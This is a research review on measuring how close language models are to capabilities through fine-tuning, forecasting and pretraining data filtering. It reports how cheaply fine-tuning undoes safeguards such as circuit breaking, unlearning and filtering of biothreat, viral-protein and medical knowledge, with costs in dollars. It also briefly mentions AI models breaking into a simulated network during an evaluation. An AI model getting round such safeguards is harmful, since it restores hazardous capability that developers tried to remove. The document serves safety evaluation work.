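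A model's earlier training data seems to matter a lot. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5 percent of their best result. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say it may not apply to subjects such as science.

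### The shortest program that reaches a given score

The debate over whether fine-tuning elicits abilities or teaches them is older than EDL. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a language model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which style to answer in. Supporters point out that a thousand examples can turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising well past a thousand examples.

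Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that both sides can be right, because the answer depends on the score one asks for. They define the complexity of a task for a given model as

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use the model

The program may contain a prompt, an adapter, or compressed training examples with instructions to train on them, and its length is always measured in bits. Unlike EDL, this measure includes the required score in its definition, and in that respect it is closer to the remaining training cost.

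Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that work. For Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a 4,358-bit program was enough to score 72.2 percent on GSM8K. None of the models they tested had scored above 30 percent without such help. Most of the 4,358 bits were computer code, so the examples or the prompt took up only about 650 to 1,500 bits, less than a short paragraph of ordinary text. To reach 78.4 percent, the program had to grow to about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long.

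They also compared models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to get its best score on GSM8K, 67.6 percent. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. So ordinary training can cut the information still needed by a factor of hundreds. In this case, the reason may be that the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

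These lengths are upper bounds, and some are very loose. The pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, got its best score with a program of 50 billion bits, which amounts to a complete new set of weights. But the training data compress to about 30 million bits, and a program could store the data and repeat the training, so the true length should be well under a thousandth of the one reported. Like the number of examples in a training run, such a length can show that a capability is near but not that it is far away. It also leaves out the work of finding the program, just as the 26 bytes leave out the 90,000 solutions.

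Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest judging the safety of releasing an open-weight model by how much the model shortens the program needed for an unsafe task. They didn't try this. It would require knowing how long the program must be without any model, which they say is hard to estimate.

### Twenty-nine worked solutions

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) shows how much the starting model matters. Fine-tuning on 29 reasoning traces (step-by-step written solutions) from DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse.

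A larger model also has more parameters to adjust, which might be why it learned more from so few examples. To check this, the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model using an adapter with only 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters, and the model still improved substantially. They conclude that general reasoning may already be partly latent in the larger model.

The smaller models' failure is weaker evidence that they lacked the ability. Morris and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter version's scores on several mathematics tests by training only 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. The tests may have differed, but the contrast suggests that fine-tuning on 29 long solutions from a much stronger model is a poor way to bring out a small model's abilities.

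The results from the smaller models also show a weakness in EDL. Their loss on held-out traces fell even when their reasoning scores didn't rise, because they had only become better at predicting how DeepSeek R1 writes. EDL depends only on the loss, so this improvement would count as absorbed information. To learn anything about a capability from EDL, a researcher has to check that a lower loss goes with a higher score.

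### What a measurement of EDL requires

A researcher can compute EDL only after training, because the formula includes the final loss. EDL describes how much a model absorbed, and predicting that amount beforehand is a separate problem. The researcher also needs training and test examples of the target task. To measure EDL for a dangerous capability, the developer would have to train the model on that capability, and would have to do so twice to compare the model before and after biology training.

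EDL per example is noisiest for small datasets, because its random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples. This is a problem because a developer would most want to know about abilities that a few examples can bring out. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty along with the value, which in practice means repeating the run with other examples or in a different order. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning and would need to be extended to cover reinforcement learning, even though that method achieved the most with 13 parameters.

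Finally, EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model and the data. Suppose someone trains model C again with a learning rate ten times lower. Its losses on the four gardening questions are now 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and further passes bring it to the same final loss of 0.5. EDL is 6.5 − 2 = 4.5 bits, up from 2.5, although C started with the same knowledge of gardening in both runs. A researcher who saw only the slower run could mistake elicitation for teaching and conclude that the ability was further away than it was.

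## Can the amount of fine-tuning a task needs be predicted in advance?

The sure way to find out how many examples a model needs to learn a task is to write thousands of them and fine-tune the model on larger and larger sets. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to predict the number from 32 labelled examples, without fine-tuning the model on the task. Such a prediction would be valuable for dangerous capabilities, because measuring the number directly, or computing EDL, means training the model on the capability.

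### One number for a learning curve

Je and Raffel first measured how much fine-tuning different tasks need. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 30 tasks, using between 50 and 5,000 examples of each. The tasks included sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, judging film reviews and evaluating logical expressions. Nearly all were classification or multiple choice.

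For each task, they plotted the score against the number of examples. On the vertical axis, 0 is the score before fine-tuning and 1 is the highest attainable score, which they took to be the human score or the model's own best, whichever was higher. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, with 5,000 examples at 1, and is logarithmic because most of the improvement comes from the first few hundred examples. A task's data efficiency is the area under this curve (AUC). An AUC near 1 means the model makes most of its possible gain with very few examples.

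To get from an AUC back to a number of examples, they approximate the curve by

performance = nᵖ, with p = (1 − AUC) / AUC

where n is the position on the horizontal axis. The area under nᵖ between 0 and 1 is 1/(p + 1), and this choice of p makes it equal to the AUC.

The halfway point on the logarithmic axis is about 71 examples, the square root of 5,000. The table gives the curve for two values of the AUC.

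| | AUC of 0.8 | AUC of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Share of the attainable gain after 71 examples | 84% | 35% |
| Examples needed for 90% of the gain | about 270 | about 2,800 |

Suppose a model starts at 40 percent on both a gardening quiz and a chess quiz, and could reach 90 percent on either. If the AUC is 0.8 for gardening and 0.4 for chess, fine-tuning on 71 examples would raise the model's score to 82 percent on gardening and 58 percent on chess.

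### Predicting the AUC from gradients

The prediction depends on how similar the gradients are across examples of the same task, whereas the affinity methods described earlier compare gradients between tasks. If two examples change the weights in similar ways, training on one also helps with the other, so the task should need few examples.

Je and Raffel ran the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and picked out the tenth it was least confident about. They drew 32 of these at random, labelled them, computed the gradient for each, and took the median cosine similarity over all the pairs. A straight line then converts the similarity into an AUC:

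predicted AUC = 0.310 + 0.545 × median similarity

Each task's AUC was predicted from a line fitted to the other 29 tasks. The predictions were off by 0.086 on average, and the rank correlation between similarity and AUC was 0.675.

Je and Raffel describe this as an error of 8.6 percent, but that is 8.6 percent of the AUC scale, and the error in the number of examples can be much larger. For a task with an AUC of 0.42, the average for the 30 tasks, the curve shows that reaching 80 percent of the attainable gain takes about 1,400 examples. If the predicted AUC is 0.086 too high or too low, the estimate becomes 880 or 2,000. For a task with an AUC of 0.70, the same error changes the estimate from about 160 examples to about 40 or 390. The relative error is therefore greatest when the model needs little training, which are the cases that would worry a safety team most.

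The method also looks better than it should because the paper compares it with a baseline that assumes a model doesn't improve at all until it has 5,000 examples. That baseline has an error of 0.391. Going by the published values, guessing the average AUC of the other 29 tasks would give an error of about 0.13, and using the gradients lowers that by about a third. Je and Raffel also tried the size of the gradients, the model's confidence, and the similarity of gradients among randomly chosen examples. These gave errors between 0.124 and 0.133, about the same as guessing the average.

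Even so, the predictions would save a developer some labelling. For a target of 70 percent of the attainable gain, a developer who followed them would label 219 more examples than necessary on average, compared with 3,860 for one who labelled all 5,000 at the start. For a target of 95 percent, the excess was 1,115 examples compared with 1,699. Some predictions were too low, and correcting them took one extra round of training on average.

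### Where the predictions miss

Je and Raffel single out two tests on which the predicted number of examples was further off: MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MedMCQA, which uses questions from medical entrance exams. Even with 10,000 examples, the model stayed below about 75 percent of human level on both, so a curve that reaches the top by 5,000 examples can't fit these results. Both tests cover a great deal of knowledge, and a few thousand questions can probably teach only a small part of it.

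For other slow tasks, the straight line will tend to make the model look closer to the goal than it is. It can't predict an AUC below 0.31 unless most pairs of gradients point in opposing directions, but seven of the 30 tasks had AUCs between 0.17 and 0.29.

Je and Raffel then applied the same line to ten new tasks, including four in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one. The average error rose to 0.109, and one of the four was a clear outlier. They suggest that the scoring may be the cause, since the written answers could earn partial credit and answers on the original tasks could not. All four tasks ask for short answers to questions, so they provide little evidence about tasks like writing essays or computer programs.

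The line doesn't carry over to other models. For Mistral 7B the slope was 0.797 instead of 0.545, and the correlation was weaker for both Mistral and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Making predictions for a new model requires first fine-tuning it on a collection of other tasks to find its line.

A low similarity can also mean either that the model will learn the task slowly or that it has already learned it, and only a test score can distinguish the two. After the model had trained on 50 examples of a task, the average similarity fell from 0.21 to 0.11 because there was less left to gain. Je and Raffel made this comparison only after training on the task itself. The company with the biology model would need to know how training on a different subject changes the estimate.

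### Does a higher starting score mean faster learning?

Je and Raffel found little sign that a model learns a task faster if it already does fairly well at it. The rank correlation between starting accuracy and AUC was −0.31, so tasks with higher starting accuracy had, if anything, slightly lower data efficiency. The model started at 85 percent on yes-or-no questions about a passage, with an AUC of 0.17, and at 82 percent on spotting legal sentences that overrule an earlier decision, with an AUC of 0.52. On two puzzles, it started at 20 and 25 percent, with AUCs of 0.26 and 0.77.

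*A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (Ingram and Merritt, 2025), from the same month, gives evidence for the opposite conclusion. It used puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Ingram and Merritt took a very small model, with 1.7 million parameters, and trained a separate adapter for each of 302 puzzles on 400 examples. They grouped the puzzles by "neural affinity", which is different from task affinity and means how well a puzzle suits the network. They measured it by the share of individual cells the model got right before fine-tuning.

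| | Over 85% of cells right at the start | Under 70% right at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data to reach 90% of the final score | 15 | 45 |
| Whole grids right at the end | 58% | 8% |

The first row understates the gap because it compares each group with its own final score. The high group got about 52 percent of whole grids right after 15 passes, while the low group needed 45 passes to get about 7 percent.

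The studies disagree partly because they measure progress differently. The AUC measures how quickly a model closes the gap that remains. On the yes-or-no questions, that gap was only 5 points, from 85 to 90 percent, and the last few points may be the hardest to gain. This task had the lowest AUC of the 30, but the model would have needed no examples if the goal had been 80 percent. The AUC can therefore rank tasks quite differently from the amount of training needed to reach a set score.

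The starting scores also measure different things. Je and Raffel counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a model could score badly because it didn't know the required wording. On a task about interpreting indirect answers, such as a reply that hints at "no", accuracy rose from 11 to 91 percent with an AUC of 0.67. Much of that gain may have come from learning the labels. In the grid study, every answer had the same format and the model had already trained on the same 400 puzzles, so its starting score better indicated how much of each puzzle it had learned. Ingram and Merritt also measured computation, by counting passes through a fixed set of examples, whereas Je and Raffel varied the number of examples.

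Ingram and Merritt argue that 400 examples are enough to rule out a lack of data as the cause of the low scores, which they attribute to the network's design. They can't establish this from their own experiment, because they didn't try larger sets. They have better evidence from another group's models, which were trained on up to a million examples per puzzle. Those models solved 78 percent of puzzles of the type Ingram and Merritt had judged best suited to such networks, and 52 percent of the types they had judged least suited.

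### Predicting the final score from a short trial

If the training data already exist, a developer can run the first steps of fine-tuning and predict the final result. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) combine 14 measurements of the dataset, such as how repetitive it is, with 10 taken during a trial run of 100 training steps. They trained a predictor on the results of completed fine-tuning runs and tested it on 370 others. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, its typical error on the final MMLU score was 1.5 percentage points. The error was 3.5 points with only the dataset measurements and 3.4 with only the trial run.

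Errors were larger for other base models, at 5.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 3.8 for a small Qwen model, even though each had a predictor trained on its own runs. These models had fewer runs, which probably explains part of the difference. The predictor was also less reliable for unusually high scores, which are the ones a safety team would be looking for. Only 2.9 percent of the test runs, or about 11, scored above 70 percent on MMLU, and selecting runs with predicted scores above 70 percent missed 16 percent of them.

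TuneAhead predicts the score that fine-tuning on a given dataset will produce, while Je and Raffel predict how much data is needed to reach a target score. TuneAhead requires far more input, including the full dataset and hundreds of finished runs.

How long the trial must be depends on the task. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the prediction error into a part that no trial can remove and a part that shrinks as the trial gets longer:

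error ≈ floor + K / c^α

Here c is the number of trial steps, K sets the size of the removable part, and α is how fast that part shrinks as the trial gets longer. If α is 1, doubling the trial length halves the removable part. If α is 0.25, halving the removable part takes a trial 16 times as long. The paper estimates K and α from the spread of results over 1,500 runs at each trial length. For judging the sentiment of a sentence, the outcome was clear almost immediately. For GSM8K mathematics problems, scores often stayed flat for a long time before improving, and a short trial gave unstable predictions. The paper puts complex code generation in the same group. For tasks with very noisy labels, the floor was so high that longer trials hardly helped.

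### Forecasting what larger models will do

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which researchers call emergence. Smaller models score no better than guessing, and past a certain size the scores begin to climb. This makes forecasting difficult, because scores at chance level show no trend to extend.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning reveals a trend. A model too weak to do a task from a few examples in its prompt may rise above chance after fine-tuning, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models manage it. They measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, which is lower for stronger models, and describe the score by

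score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fitting the formula to many fine-tuning runs. This α is unrelated to the one for trial runs.

Suppose α is 1, and models start to improve on a gardening quiz at a loss of 2.1 when fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and at 2.0 when fine-tuned on 100. Each tenfold cut in the data lowers the threshold by 0.1, so it would be 1.9 with 10 examples, which are few enough to fit in a prompt. The forecast is that a future model with a loss below 1.9 will start to answer gardening questions without fine-tuning. The method thus connects two kinds of distance, since the amount of fine-tuning a weak model needs indicates how much more pretraining would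 make the fine-tuning unnecessary.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then withheld the stronger versions to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU and GSM8K, it succeeded using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to emerge, while tests of common sense and grammar required models trained with about half. They point out that OpenAI has forecast scores across a 1,000-fold increase in computation, but for abilities on which models already scored above chance.

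They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of the problems. They predicted that the ability to solve them would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast remains untested because checking it would require a far larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2.

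Later work suggests that a single threshold is too simple. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares small models that differ only in the random seed used for training. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million eventually learned a task that involved repeating text, but the ability could appear at very different points in training. Some smaller models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but a forecast that is right on average can still be wrong about an individual model. Snell and colleagues fitted their formula to versions from a single training run, which can't show this kind of variation.

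In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted emergence in individual runs of small models by watching for an internal structure that forms before the ability does. This works only for abilities whose precursor researchers have already identified. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 training steps of warning.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) make their forecasts without fine-tuning. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, they give a model a worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps of a correct solution. Their measures forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computation with about half the error of existing methods. That range is much longer than the fourfold one from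 fine-tuning, but the two aren't directly comparable because Snell and colleagues used only models that were still roughly at chance.

### From short answers to long tasks

These methods have had little testing on tasks that require more than a single answer. Je and Raffel's tasks end in a label or a few words, and TuneAhead's evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and summaries of conversations. The programming problems in APPS are longer, but the forecast for them has not been tested. Patel and colleagues use the hardest tasks, competition mathematics and programming, but the model still writes only one solution to each problem. Their measures ranked 18 models on six hard benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.81.

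None of these experiments covers long agentic work, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal, as the OpenAI models did when they broke into AISI's simulated network. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a particular task may help less when an agent has to combine many skills.

The learning curve could also have a different shape, with the model improving a great deal before its success rate moves. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task in 0.5 percent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes it in 61 percent. Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, so the contrast would usually be less extreme. But Ingram and Merritt saw something similar in their grids. After fine-tuning, the model got more than 80 percent of the cells right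 on 210 of the 302 puzzles but fewer than 10 percent of the grids entirely right. On such tasks, a forecast based on the success rate alone would overestimate how far away the ability is.

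## How much training restores knowledge left out of pretraining?

One safeguard against dangerous capabilities is to remove text on hazardous subjects from a model's pretraining data, so the model never learns about them. Researchers test this by pretraining two models in the same way, one on all the data and one on filtered data. They fine-tune the filtered model on the missing subject and measure how much training it needs to match the unfiltered model.

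Researchers built these pairs of models to test a safeguard, but the pairs also provide a natural experiment on the distance between capabilities. The filtered model trained only on benign data, apart from whatever slipped past the filter, so its score on the missing subject shows what benign data alone can teach. The amount of further training it needs to match the unfiltered model's score measures its distance from that score.

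Suppose two models train on the same library, except that one never sees the gardening books. On a four-option gardening quiz, where guessing scores 25 percent, the model with the full library scores 70 percent and the filtered model scores 40. The filtered model still scores 15 points above chance, compared with the full model's 45, because it learned some gardening from books on cookery and botany. If it then needs 2 million tokens of gardening text to reach 70 percent, its distance from that score is 2 million tokens.

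In these experiments, both models get the same benign training, and only the hazardous text differs. The experiments therefore measure how far a model is from the missing subject after benign training, but not how far it was before. The company with the biology model would also need to know the earlier distance.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. They tested the models on a proxy benchmark, a harmless test used in place of testing a dangerous capability directly.

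O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the benchmark, because always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46 percent. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together and counts the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, and their unrelated abilities showed no loss.

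The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models were far more resistant to this than models with other safeguards, which fine-tuning can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Those safeguards are added after pretraining and suppress knowledge the model already has, so undoing them largely means eliciting that knowledge, while a filtered model has to learn it.

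Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology showed the same difference. It didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the proxy benchmark, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. So unrelated training can restore suppressed knowledge without teaching knowledge that was left out of pretraining. This result doesn't show what training on ordinary biology would do.

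A higher test score may not mean that a model has learned the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the missing subject, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn, but this often raised the models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the models had picked up enough of a general sense of the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions. A small rise in a proxy score after biology training could have the same cause.

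The filtered models did well on 1,000 new questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could still use the knowledge they lacked. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed measuring distance by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. By that measure, the models needed a paragraph of added text to answer any one question, but much more to know the whole subject. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model.

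### What non-viral proteins teach about viral ones

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) shows more clearly how much benign data teaches about an excluded subject. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. The researchers pretrained such models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with different sets of viral proteins left out.

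The exclusions were nested. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 percent of the data. Wider ones removed proteins from all viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, then from all viruses. The widest removed 4.8 percent of the data, including non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The two widest exclusions were tested at all five model sizes, and the narrower ones only at sizes up to 650 million parameters.

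In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect what a protein does. The score is the rank correlation between a model's predictions and laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| | Viral proteins | Non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Trained without any viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

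The filtered models made nearly all of the unfiltered models' improvement on non-viral proteins and 36 percent of their improvement on viral ones. The larger models therefore learned about a third as much about viral proteins from benign data alone as they would have otherwise. The 95 percent confidence interval is 13 to 60 percent and doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once.

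Related subjects were not always close in training space. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, a model with 650 million parameters got worse mainly on those families, and the remaining viral proteins did little to make up for the missing ones.

Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the gap between the two only narrowed from about 0.12 to 0.09. On other viral tests, whose proteins were not similar to any in the fine-tuning data, the filtered model closed 33 percent of the original gap. The benign fine-tuning therefore improved performance on the excluded subject, but most of what filtering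 had removed was still missing.

### Under 80 dollars to catch up

Maiwald and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They report the compute this took in exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The table gives the compute needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on a group of viral proteins where the filtered models were slow to catch up. The gap beside it is averaged over all viral proteins and measured in nats, a unit of loss equal to about 1.44 bits. The prices assume that an H100, a chip widely used for training, rents for $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its peak speed.

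| Parameters | Gap before fine-tuning | Computation to catch up | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 nats | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 15 cents |
| 35 million | 0.02 nats | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.09 nats | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | about 1 dollar |
| 650 million | 0.16 nats | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | about 14 dollars |
| 3 billion | 0.26 nats | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 47–79 dollars |

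The compute estimates are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. They tested the largest model only four times, so its range is the widest. That case required the most compute in the study, but the same model needed only 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs to catch up on mutation effects.

The restored model could match the unfiltered model's score and still differ from it in other ways, as models A and B differed in the Portuguese example. Maiwald and colleagues checked for this by giving the restored and unfiltered models the same further fine-tuning on mutation effects. The two improved at the same rate and ended within 0.005 of each other, on both viral and non-viral proteins. By this test, the restored model was no further from the new task than the unfiltered model was.

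Fine-tuning filtered models with 650 million parameters on viral proteins closed gaps of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on the viral groups that filtering had harmed most. It also slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a case of negative transfer.

The target in all these comparisons is the unfiltered model's performance, which may be low. Filtering tended to reduce performance most on the virus families that the unfiltered model predicted best. If a model is poor at a subject even when trained on all the data, filtering can remove little skill, so a filtered model may need little training to match it and still be far from real competence. Maiwald and colleagues note that this family of protein models does relatively badly on viral proteins, and that their tests measure skill with such proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

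### Do larger models recover more easily?

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had found the opposite in language models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained some models without medical documents and others on documents with only the medical words and phrases removed, so a page on farming could keep everything except its remarks about disease.

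Most of the disagreement could come from how the two studies set the length of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford increased the amount of data in proportion to model size. The invented numbers below show how this difference can reverse the trend.

| | Small model | Model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed to catch up | 1 million | 3 million |
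| Share of pretraining, if both trained on 1 billion tokens | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Share of pretraining, if the larger trained on 10 billion | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The fine-tuning is the same in both cases, but the share rises with model size in one and falls in the other.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of tokens needed to catch up doesn't always rise with model size, as it did in the protein models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the experiment on medicine with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. After document filtering, the smallest model needed 0.13 million tokens to catch up and the largest needed 0.10 million.

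The size of the initial gap may account for this. In the protein study, larger models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but they also started with a much larger gap, which outweighed the faster learning. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, the extra loss that filtering caused on medical questions hardly changed with size, at 1.39 for the smallest model and 1.27 for the largest. With a similar gap to close, larger models that learn faster would need fewer tokens.

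Despite both trends, larger models took more total computation to restore. Each token takes about nine times as much computation in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model as in their smallest, so the total needed to catch up still rose about sevenfold. The total also rose with size in the protein models.

### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford also measured the distance in pretraining, as the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss on medical text. For their largest model trained without medical words and phrases, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation the filtered model had used. For the one trained without medical documents, it was about 1/30. Removing words and phrases was more thorough because medical remarks also appear in documents about other subjects.

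A slowdown of this size can correspond to a fairly modest difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose loss falls by 10 percent with every tenfold increase in computation. A factor of 7,000 is nearly four such increases, so the filtered model's loss would be about 50 percent higher than that of an unfiltered model trained with the same computation. The exact factor is also uncertain, because Rathi and Radford's models spanned only about two orders of magnitude of computation, and the estimate extends the trend well below the smallest of them.

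The slowdown measures how inefficiently benign text teaches medicine, but it is little guide to how much medical text would be enough to restore the knowledge. Similarly, a reader without gardening books might have to go through thousands of other books to learn what one gardening book explains about pruning, but could learn it in an afternoon from the right book. A capability can therefore be close for a developer who trains on the subject itself, even if it is very far away for one who continues with benign training.

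### Pushing knowledge away during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi tried to increase the distance further. They pretrained models on filtered data and, at regular intervals during training, raised the loss on some of the removed medical documents, a step they call suppression. They compared this with two kinds of filtering and with an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle column shows how much higher each model's loss on correct answers to medical questions was than an unfiltered model's. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on unseen medical text.

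| Method | Extra loss before fine-tuning | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Removing words and phrases | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Catching up after suppression took 20 times as much training as catching up after removing documents alone. The factor was 3 in the smallest model and grew with each increase in model size. In the billion-parameter model, suppression had little effect on general text, though it raised the loss on biology questions somewhat.

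The unlearning row clearly shows that a model can score poorly on a capability that is nearby in training space. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model scored lowest of the four on medical questions. It then needed only 1.5 times as much medical text as the model that had simply missed the documents, and less than a tenth as much as the suppressed model, which had started with a better score.

The 2.09 million tokens measure only the distance to predicting medical text as well as the unfiltered model does. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning far beyond that point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. It was therefore farther from answering medical questions well than from predicting medical text well.

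They pretrained each model only once, and they caution that the results may not extend to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

### Steps, tokens and dollars

A factor of 20 sounds large, but 2.09 million tokens is 0.010 percent of what the model had read in pretraining. The number of steps can mislead in the same way. A training step may process a few hundred tokens or a few million, so a count of steps means little until someone says how large they were and how large the model is. The usual estimate of the computation is

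operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

since each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the gradient. Suppose a model with a billion parameters trains for 1,000 steps of 10,000 tokens each. That is 10 million tokens and 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 0.06 exaFLOPs. At Maiwald and colleagues' prices it would cost about 20 cents.

The table puts the main results in common units. The computation comes from this formula, except for the protein model. The prices are approximate.

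| | Tokens | Share of pretraining | Computation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million | 0.06% | 13 exaFLOPs | 50 dollars |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.2–0.4% | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 47–79 dollars |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion, filtering alone | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 0.0006 exaFLOPs | under 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion, with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 0.013 exaFLOPs | 4 cents |

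The first row gives the length of the longest test, while the others give the point at which the model caught up. Even so, the top two rows are similar, and the two papers draw nearly opposite conclusions from similar results. O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the best resistance to fine-tuning yet achieved, which was true compared with earlier safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as not durable, which is also true relative to what an individual can afford, since they estimate that the 10,000 steps cost about 50 dollars.

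O'Brien and colleagues accept that their figure isn't large in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, and the extra steps cost little. They think the real obstacle may be getting good training data. The harmless proxy data and questions for hazardous subjects cost their makers more than 200,000 dollars, and truly hazardous data might take even rarer expertise. But they say nobody yet understands how the effort put into such data relates to how well training on it works.

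The prices in the table leave this out and cover only one successful run. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, tried several training settings for each model and reported the fastest. The price of one run therefore understates the cost for a beginner, who might pay for many failed attempts. It may overstate the cost for an expert, since a better method could need less training.

### Can anyone guarantee that a model will learn slowly?

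Instead of relying on these measurements, a developer might try to release a model that provably takes a very long time to fine-tune. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is possible.

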